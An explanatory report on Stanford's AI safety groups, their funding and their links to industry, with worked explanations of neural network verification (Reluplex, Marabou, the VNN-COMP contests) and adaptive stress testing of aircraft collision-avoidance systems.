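# AI safety work at Stanford: the Center for AI Safety, CRFM, HAI and the Existential Risks Initiative

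## The Stanford groups and how they are connected

Stanford University has no single AI safety program. Its researchers started five relevant groups, one a year from 2017 to 2021: the AI Index, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The AI Index publishes an annual statistical report on the field. Engineers at the Center for AI Safety try to prove, or at least test, that aircraft, cars and other machines that use AI will operate safely. HAI is a university-wide institute that funds research, teaches and advises governments. SERI works on threats to human survival, including AI. Researchers at CRFM evaluate large AI models and measure how much their makers disclose.

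### HAI and the two projects inside it

HAI is the biggest of the five and now contains two of the others. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and James Landay founded it in 2019 with John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. In May 2026 Stanford merged it with a data science initiative, which brought a computing cluster, and kept the HAI name. Before the merger, HAI had a network of more than 400 scholars and $60 million in cumulative grant funding, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Landay is the director and Russell Wald the executive director. Li keeps the title of founding director and advises the university's president on AI. Safety is a fairly small part of HAI's work. Its staff run a boot camp on AI for congressional policymakers and publish the AI Index, and its centers also study the digital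 economy and sensors that help old people live at home.

CRFM opened inside HAI in August 2021 under the computer scientist Percy Liang. It is named after foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), more than 175 researchers from over ten departments joined at the start, and over 100 scholars had already written a 200-page report on the opportunities and risks of these models. The founders objected that only industry had the engineers and computers to build foundation models, and that companies often withheld even the data and code outsiders would need to reproduce the work. CRFM's two best-known products both grew out of these concerns. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a framework for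 testing models, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about their models.

Some of the companies that CRFM grades also support it. Stanford CRFM's *Support our research on foundation models* names Google as a supporter and thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Microsoft, among others, for credits to use their models. It also thanks Together for computing power. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, according to his speaker's biography for Liang (2026), in *Marin*. Free credits are hard to do without when every query to a commercial model costs money, but they give CRFM a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it scores.

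The AI Index is older than HAI. It began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary started with an endowment in 2014. AI100 panels report every five years, and Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, wanted more frequent data. When the first Index came out in November 2017, he told Stanford News, "In many ways, we are flying blind" (*Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, 2017). AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao funded the first Index.

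HAI now hosts the Index, and AI100 also runs its own study out of HAI. Shoham's original steering committee for the Index included Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Stanford HAI (2026) announced in January that all four are still on the committee, which Perrault chairs with Yolanda Gil. The Index's ninth edition appeared on 13 April 2026, with nine chapters that run from technical performance to public opinion, according to AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report Released* (2026).

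### The Center for AI Safety and its namesake

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is part of the School of Engineering. It seems to date from 2018, when Mykel Kochenderfer became co-director according to a copy of his Stanford profile, Coursalytics' *Mykel Kochenderfer*. An early membership sheet from the center lists only four professors: Kochenderfer, Clark Barrett, David Dill and Dorsa Sadigh. By February 2026 the center had at least 16 affiliated faculty from seven departments, eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than 30 graduate students, according to its *Executive Overview* (2026).

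Three co-directors lead the Center, with Kiana Jafari as executive director. Barrett is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Grace Gao works on navigation. Kochenderfer studies how machines should decide under uncertainty, and his research contributed to the international standard for collision avoidance between aircraft. People at the Center produce verification and testing methods, open-source software, many courses, and textbooks such as *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), which Kochenderfer wrote with Sydney Katz and others. The Center has no flagship publication comparable to the AI Index.

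The student list gives a fair idea of the center's research priorities. On the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page, four doctoral students list their subject as navigation or positioning on the Moon. Two graduate students list alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The center has nevertheless been giving more attention to language models. "Foundation model safety" is one of five research areas in the 2026 overview but was not among the three broad topics in the early sheet. The program for the October meeting, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* (2026), included safety chiefs from the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere.

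The Stanford Center for AI Safety has almost the same name as a San Francisco nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, often shortened to CAIS. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit, which is not part of Stanford. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers that mention "the Center for AI Safety" without naming a university usually mean the nonprofit. The Stanford group sometimes calls itself SAFE, which makes the two slightly easier to tell apart. Their subjects differ but overlap. Barrett, of the Stanford group, describes existential risk in the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett* as "one of the aspects of AI safety we care about at the center."

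### SERI and the people in more than one group

SERI started on 15 May 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* traces it to an undergraduate course, "Preventing Human Extinction," which Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards taught together. Luby, a professor of medicine who specializes in infectious disease, and Edwards, who directs Stanford's program on science, technology and society, became SERI's co-directors. *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (Veit, 2020) credits a student, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, with helping to design SERI. The initiative is a loose collaboration of faculty and students, funded by philanthropic grants, and it mainly runs the course, undergraduate research fellowships and a regular conference.

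Luby and Edwards are also affiliated faculty at the Center for AI Safety. Kochenderfer is an associate director of HAI, as are two of the Center's affiliates, Emma Brunskill, who works on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and the political philosopher Rob Reich. They are three of the twelve faculty associate directors listed in Stanford HAI's *People of HAI*. Sadigh, one of the Center's first four professors, is a senior fellow at HAI. Liang is not listed among the Center's faculty, so the two groups at Stanford that do the most technical testing of AI have no leader in common.

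Lists of names make it hard to judge how strong these ties are, because an affiliation can mean years of joint research or a talk every two years. For example, the Center's 2026 overview describes Luby as someone who frames catastrophic AI risk alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. But Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* lists SERI's concerns as nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism, accidents and extreme climate change, and does not include AI.

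People also move between these groups and AI companies. Azalia Mirhoseini, a computer scientist on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's list, previously worked at Anthropic on the reliability of its model Claude. An undated membership sheet from the Center lists the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as faculty. He took over a Stanford research center for the behavioral sciences in July 2026 and left a month later to run Anthropic's policy and government relations worldwide, as Social Science Space reported in *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

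### Who pays for the Stanford Center

The Center is what Stanford calls an industrial affiliates program, in which companies pay a yearly fee to belong. The 2026 overview describes three tiers, each including nearly everything in the one below it.

| Tier | Fee per year | What the member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Invitations to the annual summit, a twice-yearly speaker series and online talks; logo display; discounts on some executive courses |
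| Associate | $150,000 | Also access to students for recruitment, a yearly meeting with faculty, involvement in one research theme, and the right to nominate speakers |
| Strategic | $300,000 | Also two research themes instead of one, faculty meetings twice a year, contact with several research groups, and a research project or scholar in the member's name |

Associate and Strategic members can pay extra to send a visiting scholar. Members renew annually, though the Center hopes for a three-year commitment. Earlier terms had two levels, Associate at $100,000 and Core at $300,000. Core members could join a board of advisors, which is no longer a membership benefit.

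Center researchers must share all results of member-funded research with all members and the public, and any software they release is open source. A member that gives additional money may ask for it to go to a particular research area or professor, but the program director decides the allocation.

These rules cover what happens to research results more than who chooses the research questions. The Center openly lists "direct influence on research direction" among the reasons for companies to join, and says that membership signals a company's commitment to responsible AI to regulators and customers. The early sheet explains that university policy protects the freedom of faculty to choose their topics and methods, so a company can steer the agenda only as far as professors are willing to go along. Even so, a truck company's money probably has some effect on how many people study trucks.

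The overview lists only three members. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the consulting firm Accenture are Core members (the overview still uses the old label), and a firm identified only as NRI is an Associate. If all three pay the list price, they contribute a total of $700,000 or $750,000 a year, depending on which Associate rate applies. Much of the money for 30-odd graduate students presumably comes from elsewhere. The listed federal sponsors are the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The other sponsors are Ford, Siemens, IBM, GE Global Research, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has also funded SERI. None of the leading AI developers is on the list.

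### Networks, models, benchmarks and proofs

All of these groups study systems built on neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numbers a computer has set by practicing on examples. A banking app, for example, might use one to read the handwritten amount on a check. The network receives each digit as a small picture of, say, 28 by 28 dots, or 784 brightness values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those values by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the products and a constant. It passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Later layers do much the same with the results of the layer before. The last layer produces ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the app picks the digit with the highest score.

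During training, a program rather than a person sets the network's weights. It compares the network's answers with the correct ones for thousands of sample digits and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers understand this procedure well, but they find it hard to tell from the finished weights what the network will do with a digit it hasn't seen before. The Center for AI Safety starts from this problem.

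Unlike the check reader, which does one job, a foundation model does many. Someone can use the same chatbot to translate a menu, draft a complaint to the landlord and make sense of an electricity bill. Companies also build products on these models, so a flaw in one model can turn up in all the products built on it at once.

Some developers publish the weights of their models, and others keep them on their own servers. Suppose an accountant uses a chatbot to sort clients' receipts. If the weights are closed, every receipt goes to the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor her use or cut her off. If the weights are open, she can download them and run the model offline in her own office. She can also retrain it to do things its developer had trained it to refuse, and the developer cannot recall her copy. A developer that publishes weights may well keep the training data and code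 secret. Liang's current project, Marin, is an attempt to develop models with the whole process in public view.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, like the written exam for a driver's license. Because everyone faces the same kind of questions and the same marking, an examiner can compare two strangers. But a learner who has memorized the question bank will pass and may still drive dangerously, and a model whose training data included the test items can score higher than its ability warrants.

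A benchmark is a form of testing, which is different from proof. Suppose a thermostat must never leave the heating on when its sensor reads above 25°C. That requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A tester could feed the thermostat a thousand readings, and a single reading of 26 with the heating still on would be a counterexample, showing that the thermostat violates the specification. If it passes all thousand, and the readings were a random sample of those it will meet in use, the tester can only be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 readings in 1,000. Someone who opens the thermostat and finds the rule "above 22, switch off" can prove that the heating is off at every reading above 25, including those nobody tried. But the proof covers only the rule, so the heating could still be on in a 30-degree room if the sensor wrongly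 reads 20.

It is impossible to test the check reader on every case. If each dot can take 256 shades, there are 256 to the power of 784 possible pictures, a number with almost 1,900 digits. We also can't check it by reading a short rule, because it contains only weights.

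## Proving that a neural network cannot make a given mistake

A person can learn little from reading a network's weights, but the weights only describe arithmetic, which a program can analyze. In 2017 five Stanford researchers used this fact to settle safety questions about networks designed to keep drones from hitting other aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that looks for an input on which a network breaks a given rule and, if there is none, can prove it. Three of the five, Clark Barrett, David Dill and Mykel Kochenderfer, were later among the Center for AI Safety's first professors.

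### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which engineers developed after midair collisions between airliners. For a newer system, ACAS X, designers treated the choice of advisories as a problem of deciding under uncertainty, and had a computer calculate which ones best reduce the risk of collision without raising needless alarms. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, issues advisories to turn left or right.

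That calculation produced a table of situations and advisories that took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for the certified hardware on an aircraft. Kochenderfer and others therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table. To make it faster, they later replaced the single network with 45 small ones, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each covers one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height (nine possibilities). The inputs to each network are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, called the intruder, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" and for weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

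Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such testing works reasonably well for a table, which has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives answers for all the values in between, and any of those could be wrong.

To prove a property of the networks, the researchers first had to state it in numbers. One property covers an intruder straight ahead and flying toward the drone. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, no more than 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) off the nose, and on a nearly opposite heading. The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. In all such cases, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score. A solver then searches for an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" does get the lowest score. Any such input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the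 network. If the solver shows that there is none, the property holds for every input in the range.

The proof shows only that the network never classifies the situation as safe when two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second from 1,800 feet away. The drone might still not escape, because the aircraft will meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second won't help much in that time. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to check that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

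### How Reluplex searches for an input

Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of weighted sums. Programmers have long used the simplex method, an efficient way to find numbers that satisfy a set of such equations and limits. But simplex cannot handle the last step in each node, which replaces a negative sum with zero. This function is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is written ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A node is active when it passes its sum on and inactive when it outputs zero. Reluplex, a contraction of "ReLU" and "simplex," extends the simplex method to cover this step.

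The algorithm represents each node by two variables, one for the sum that arrives and one for the value that the node passes on. Ordinary linear equations then connect the layers, and the only other requirement is that the two variables of each node match, meaning that the outgoing value equals max(0, incoming sum). Reluplex allows variables to be wrong for a while and repairs them one at a time:

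1. Set every variable to 0.
2. If a variable is outside its limits, move it inside them, and adjust other variables until the equations hold again.
3. Once all variables are within their limits, look for a node whose two variables do not match, and change one to fit the other. If this pushes something else out of its limits, go back to step 2.
4. If the same node has needed five repairs, split the problem in two. Assume in one branch that the node is active and in the other that it is inactive. Either way its ReLU becomes an ordinary linear equation.
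5. Stop when all the requirements hold at once, which gives a counterexample, or when every branch has ended in a contradiction, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. The hidden nodes receive the sums p and q and pass on the values P and Q, respectively. The weights give the equations p = x, q = −x and y = P + Q. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

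| Step | x | p | P | q | Q | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not P + Q |
| Raise P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | P is not max(0, p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q is not −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

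The answer is yes: an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5. The search needed a single ReLU repair and no splits. (The paper describes this network's output as always identical to its input. With these equations it is actually the absolute value of the input, which comes to the same thing between 0 and 1.)

The same network shows how a search ends when the answer is no. Suppose the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of 1.5. Since p is at most 1 and q is at most 0, P is at most 1 and Q is 0, so y is at most 1, which immediately rules out 1.5. Reluplex keeps calculating tighter limits like these as it searches, because they often show that a node must be active or must be inactive, in which case it doesn't need to split on that node.

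If the input now ranges from −1 to 1, P and Q can each be as high as 1. These limits would allow an output of 2, so the algorithm has to split. If the upper node is active, x is at least 0, Q is 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, P is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both branches contradict the required output of 1.5, so no such input exists. One split settled both nodes. Similarly, in the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the nodes often settled all the others.

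### Why the problem gets hard so quickly

A solver that tried both states of every ReLU node would have to check 2^n cases for a network with n nodes. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, so it would have 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Before Reluplex, specialized tools could only handle networks with about 20 hidden nodes.

No algorithm will remove the difficulty entirely, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Network verification is in NP because one can check a supposed counterexample by running the network. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

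The proof shows how to turn the logic puzzle 3-SAT, which was already known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle is to choose which statements are true and which are false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C," is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The network adds up the results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true. A verifier that could quickly answer any question about any network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and so every other problem in NP.

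Most computer scientists think that no such fast method exists. If they are right, every complete verifier will be hopelessly slow on some networks, whatever computer it runs on. But that is the worst case. The networks that engineers care about may be much easier to verify, and engineers can also design them to be easier. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, reported that networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones. The ACAS Xu designers had chosen 45 small networks over one large one because of hardware limits, but the choice also made the proofs easier. A smaller network may be less accurate, though, so a developer might have to give up some performance to get a proof.

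### What the first tests found

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and the commercial optimizer Gurobi answered three, in about a second each. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. All eight questions had a solution, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the solvers would do at proving that no solution exists.

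The main test covered ten properties, some of them on a single network and others on most or all of the 45.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
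| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
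| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Altogether, Reluplex proved the property in 130 of 171 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. This took about ten days of computing, not counting the runs that timed out. For the first property, the search made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the number the worst case would require.

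The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already found the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 violations of property 2, they decided that the networks were fine and the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers found this acceptable. A proof is only useful if someone has specified the right property, which can be hard even for a system with five inputs.

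The team also used Reluplex to test robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the advisory. For each of five sample inputs, they checked whether any change up to a given size would alter the advisory. At one of them, the advisory was provably stable for changes of up to 0.025 in each input value, but not for changes of up to 0.05. Most later work on verification concerns this kind of robustness, largely because it is easy to specify. Researchers don't have to define the right answer in general, only require that the answer stay the same near a known example. The Reluplex team also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, but managed this only on small networks.

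### Marabou and the problem of trusting a proof

The successor to Reluplex is Marabou, which researchers at Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and elsewhere develop as open-source software. It began as a rewrite of Reluplex but, according to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), no longer uses the original algorithm by default. The replacement, DeepSoI, considers all of the nodes together rather than going from one mismatched node to the next. It adds up how far they are from satisfying their ReLUs and tries to reduce this total to zero, partly by random moves. A total of zero means it has found a valid solution. If it has to split, it chooses the node that seems to affect the total most.

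Marabou also calculates limits for the network as a whole. In the small example with inputs from −1 to 1, Reluplex had to split because it had only a separate upper limit of 1 for each of P and Q. Marabou can track how both depend on x. In that range, max(0, x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. These two expressions add up to 1, so the output cannot reach 1.5, and no split is needed. Marabou repeats this kind of calculation at each new branch of the search.

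Researchers have also used Marabou outside aviation. One group used it to check whether users of Decima, a network that schedules jobs on shared computers, could get their jobs done earlier by misstating the resources they need. The group proved that this would not work for the vast majority of the job profiles it examined, but found some for which it would.

Verifiers can also be wrong, because they are programs themselves. Even one without bugs has to round numbers. Reluplex can need millions of steps for a large network, and doing them with exact fractions would usually take at least ten times as long, so Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and, if it exceeded one millionth, recalculated the equations from the original ones. They acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness," meaning that Reluplex could still report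 a false proof.

Rounding errors do little harm when a verifier reports a counterexample, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. But a rounding error can also make the verifier discard a branch that contains a real counterexample and report a false proof, which leaves no input to test. To address this, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, made Marabou produce a certificate, a record of the proof that a much simpler program can check.

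Their example is a network with two inputs, the first between 2 and 3 and the second between −1 and 1. The first hidden node receives the first input minus the second. The next node receives −2 times what the first one passes on, and its own value is the output. Can the output be between 0.25 and 0.5? The certificate has the form of a tree with three branches, and each branch ends in a contradiction:

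- If the first node is inactive, its sum must be 0 or less. But the sum is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first node is active and the next one is inactive, the output is 0, which is less than 0.25.
- If both are active, the sum at the second node must be 0 or more. But it equals −2 times the first input plus 2 times the second, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

For the last branch, the certificate contains a short list of numbers, one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results gives an equation that cannot be true within the limits. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution. The checker only has to multiply and add, regardless of how Marabou found the numbers.

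On the ACAS Xu networks, writing certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the problem. This seems a small slowdown for a proof that someone else can check. As of 2024, though, certificates did not work with some of Marabou's features, including the mode that divides a problem among several processors.

### What the competitions show

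Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Marabou came second in 2023, ahead of every other tool that ran without graphics chips. It came third in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*.

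The 2024 report also describes an unsound result. Marabou had passed the optimizer Gurobi some questions about vision transformers, networks that process images with the same basic design as language models. Gurobi could report that there was no solution when counterexamples should exist. A rival team discovered the problem.

Marabou is not among the seven tools that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists for the 2025 contest. It is also not among the 13 that *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists for the latest contest, in July 2026. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, won both. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reported that it had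 already won four times in a row by 2024, so it has now won six. It relies mainly on limits for the whole network, which it calculates quickly on graphics chips, and splits the problem into cases when those limits are not tight enough. The same team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main part of the 2026 contest, although each benchmark needed votes from at least half of the participants.

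A newcomer called Vibecheck came a close second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers in the main contest, while α,β-CROWN gave one and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

The ACAS Xu problems are still part of the contest. The 2026 version has 186 problems, because it applies the first four properties to all 45 networks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and the French tool PyRAT each solved all 186, with less than two minutes allowed for each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. Today's hardware accounts for some of the gain over 2017, but better methods clearly matter too. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates limits and never splits cases, solved half.

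Rounding still causes trouble. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could get points. The 2026 organizers allowed no tolerance on the inputs. If a counterexample's output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. This is still a compromise, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a network running on a real computer rounds its sums. The organizers do not yet require certificates from every tool, but they hope to eventually.

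### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 contest is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants set during training), about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG16 benchmark. Each property is that small changes to some or all of the pixels in a single photograph cannot change its classification, so the proofs don't cover other photographs.

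The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers in the contest have only about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, but α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of the 200 properties for them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes most cases with a known counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

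Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but so far this has made the networks less accurate. The 2026 contest includes a classifier that labels about 84% of ordinary test images correctly; the images are small and in color. For 66% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label is correct and stays correct when each color value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For another 7%, it reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

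Language models are far larger than any of these networks. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, or 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Companies generally do not publish the sizes of the leading closed models, but there is little reason to think these models are small enough for today's verifiers.

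Of the contest's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to chatbots. One of its tasks is to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies them. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around all the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover only the tiny network, not the language model that produces the numbers.

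Extending this to a whole chatbot would require both a faster solver and a numerical definition of which conversations count and which replies are forbidden. Nobody has a good way to write that definition. Even for aircraft and cars, a full system with its sensors and surroundings is often too complicated for proof. In those cases, Stanford's engineers use methods such as adaptive stress testing, which searches simulations for likely failures.

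## Searching for likely failures when proof is out of reach

Adaptive stress testing (AST) grew out of work on ACAS Xa, which is related to the drone system in the Reluplex study. Engineers designed ACAS Xa to replace TCAS on large aircraft, and it tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on the sensors, how quickly the pilots respond and what they were doing beforehand. The testers, from NASA, Stanford and several other institutions, had only a compiled copy of the software, which they could run but not read. Searching for failures without seeing the code is called black-box validation.

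### Why random simulation finds so few failures

Testers can look for failures by simulating ordinary encounters between aircraft, but each failure takes longer to find as the system gets safer. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters in which ACAS Xa allowed about one near mid-air collision per 5,700 encounters. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

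The number of possible encounters is also enormous. An encounter in this simulator lasts up to 50 seconds, and the pilots can change what they are doing every second. With only ten options each time, a single starting position would lead to 10^50 different encounters. Random simulation also doesn't use the results of earlier runs, so even after a thousand close calls, the next run is no more likely to end in a collision than the first.

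In other settings, failures are too easy to find. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no self-driving system could prevent that crash. Engineers learn more from a crash that is fairly likely.

### How adaptive stress testing works

In AST, a second program plays against the system. It controls the disturbances, meaning everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, such as the other pilot's maneuvers, the wind or errors in the sensors. Its aim is to find the most probable series of disturbances that ends in failure. If x₀, x₁ and so on are the disturbances at each step, and s₀, s₁ and so on are the situations in which they occur, the problem is to

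maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), on the condition that the run ends in failure.

The program learns by reinforcement learning, so Lee and colleagues had to turn this aim into a reward with three parts. At every step before the end, the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is a small penalty for a likely disturbance and a large one for an unlikely one. If the run ends in failure, the program receives a fixed bonus. If the run ends safely, it loses points equal to the miss distance, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft during the run. This lets the program distinguish a close call from an uneventful run.

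Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, and adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. Consider three simulated runs of a car approaching a pedestrian, with a bonus of 100 for a crash:

| Run | Probability of each disturbance | Product | Sum of logarithms | Ending | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the pedestrian walks a bit fast and the sensor is slightly off | 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | −3.2 | Crash | 96.8 |
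| B: the pedestrian walks normally, then leaps at the car | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.00081 | −7.1 | Crash | 92.9 |
| C: the pedestrian walks normally | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.3 | Miss by 2 meters | −2.3 |

Run A scores highest because it is about 49 times as probable as run B. One disturbance with a probability of 0.001 lowers the score as much as ten with a probability of 0.5, so the program will usually score higher with several slightly unlucky events than with a single very improbable one. But the bonus has to be large. Without it, run A would score −3.2, which is lower than the score for the near miss in run C.

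The internal state of the ACAS Xa software is hidden, so the program could not set up a situation directly. It chose seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same "random" events, so the program could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play board games. The search keeps a tree of the seeds it has tried and the average reward that followed each one. In each run, it favors promising branches and gives some extra weight to those it has rarely tried, then finishes the run at random and updates the averages.

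### Near collisions in ACAS Xa

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running each 2,000 times, and found near collisions in 18. In a typical case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first advisory. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb as instructed. Other cases required a pilot to maneuver against the advisory before complying, or to accelerate suddenly toward an aircraft that was about to pass. Earlier advisories might prevent some of these near collisions but would also cause more needless alarms.

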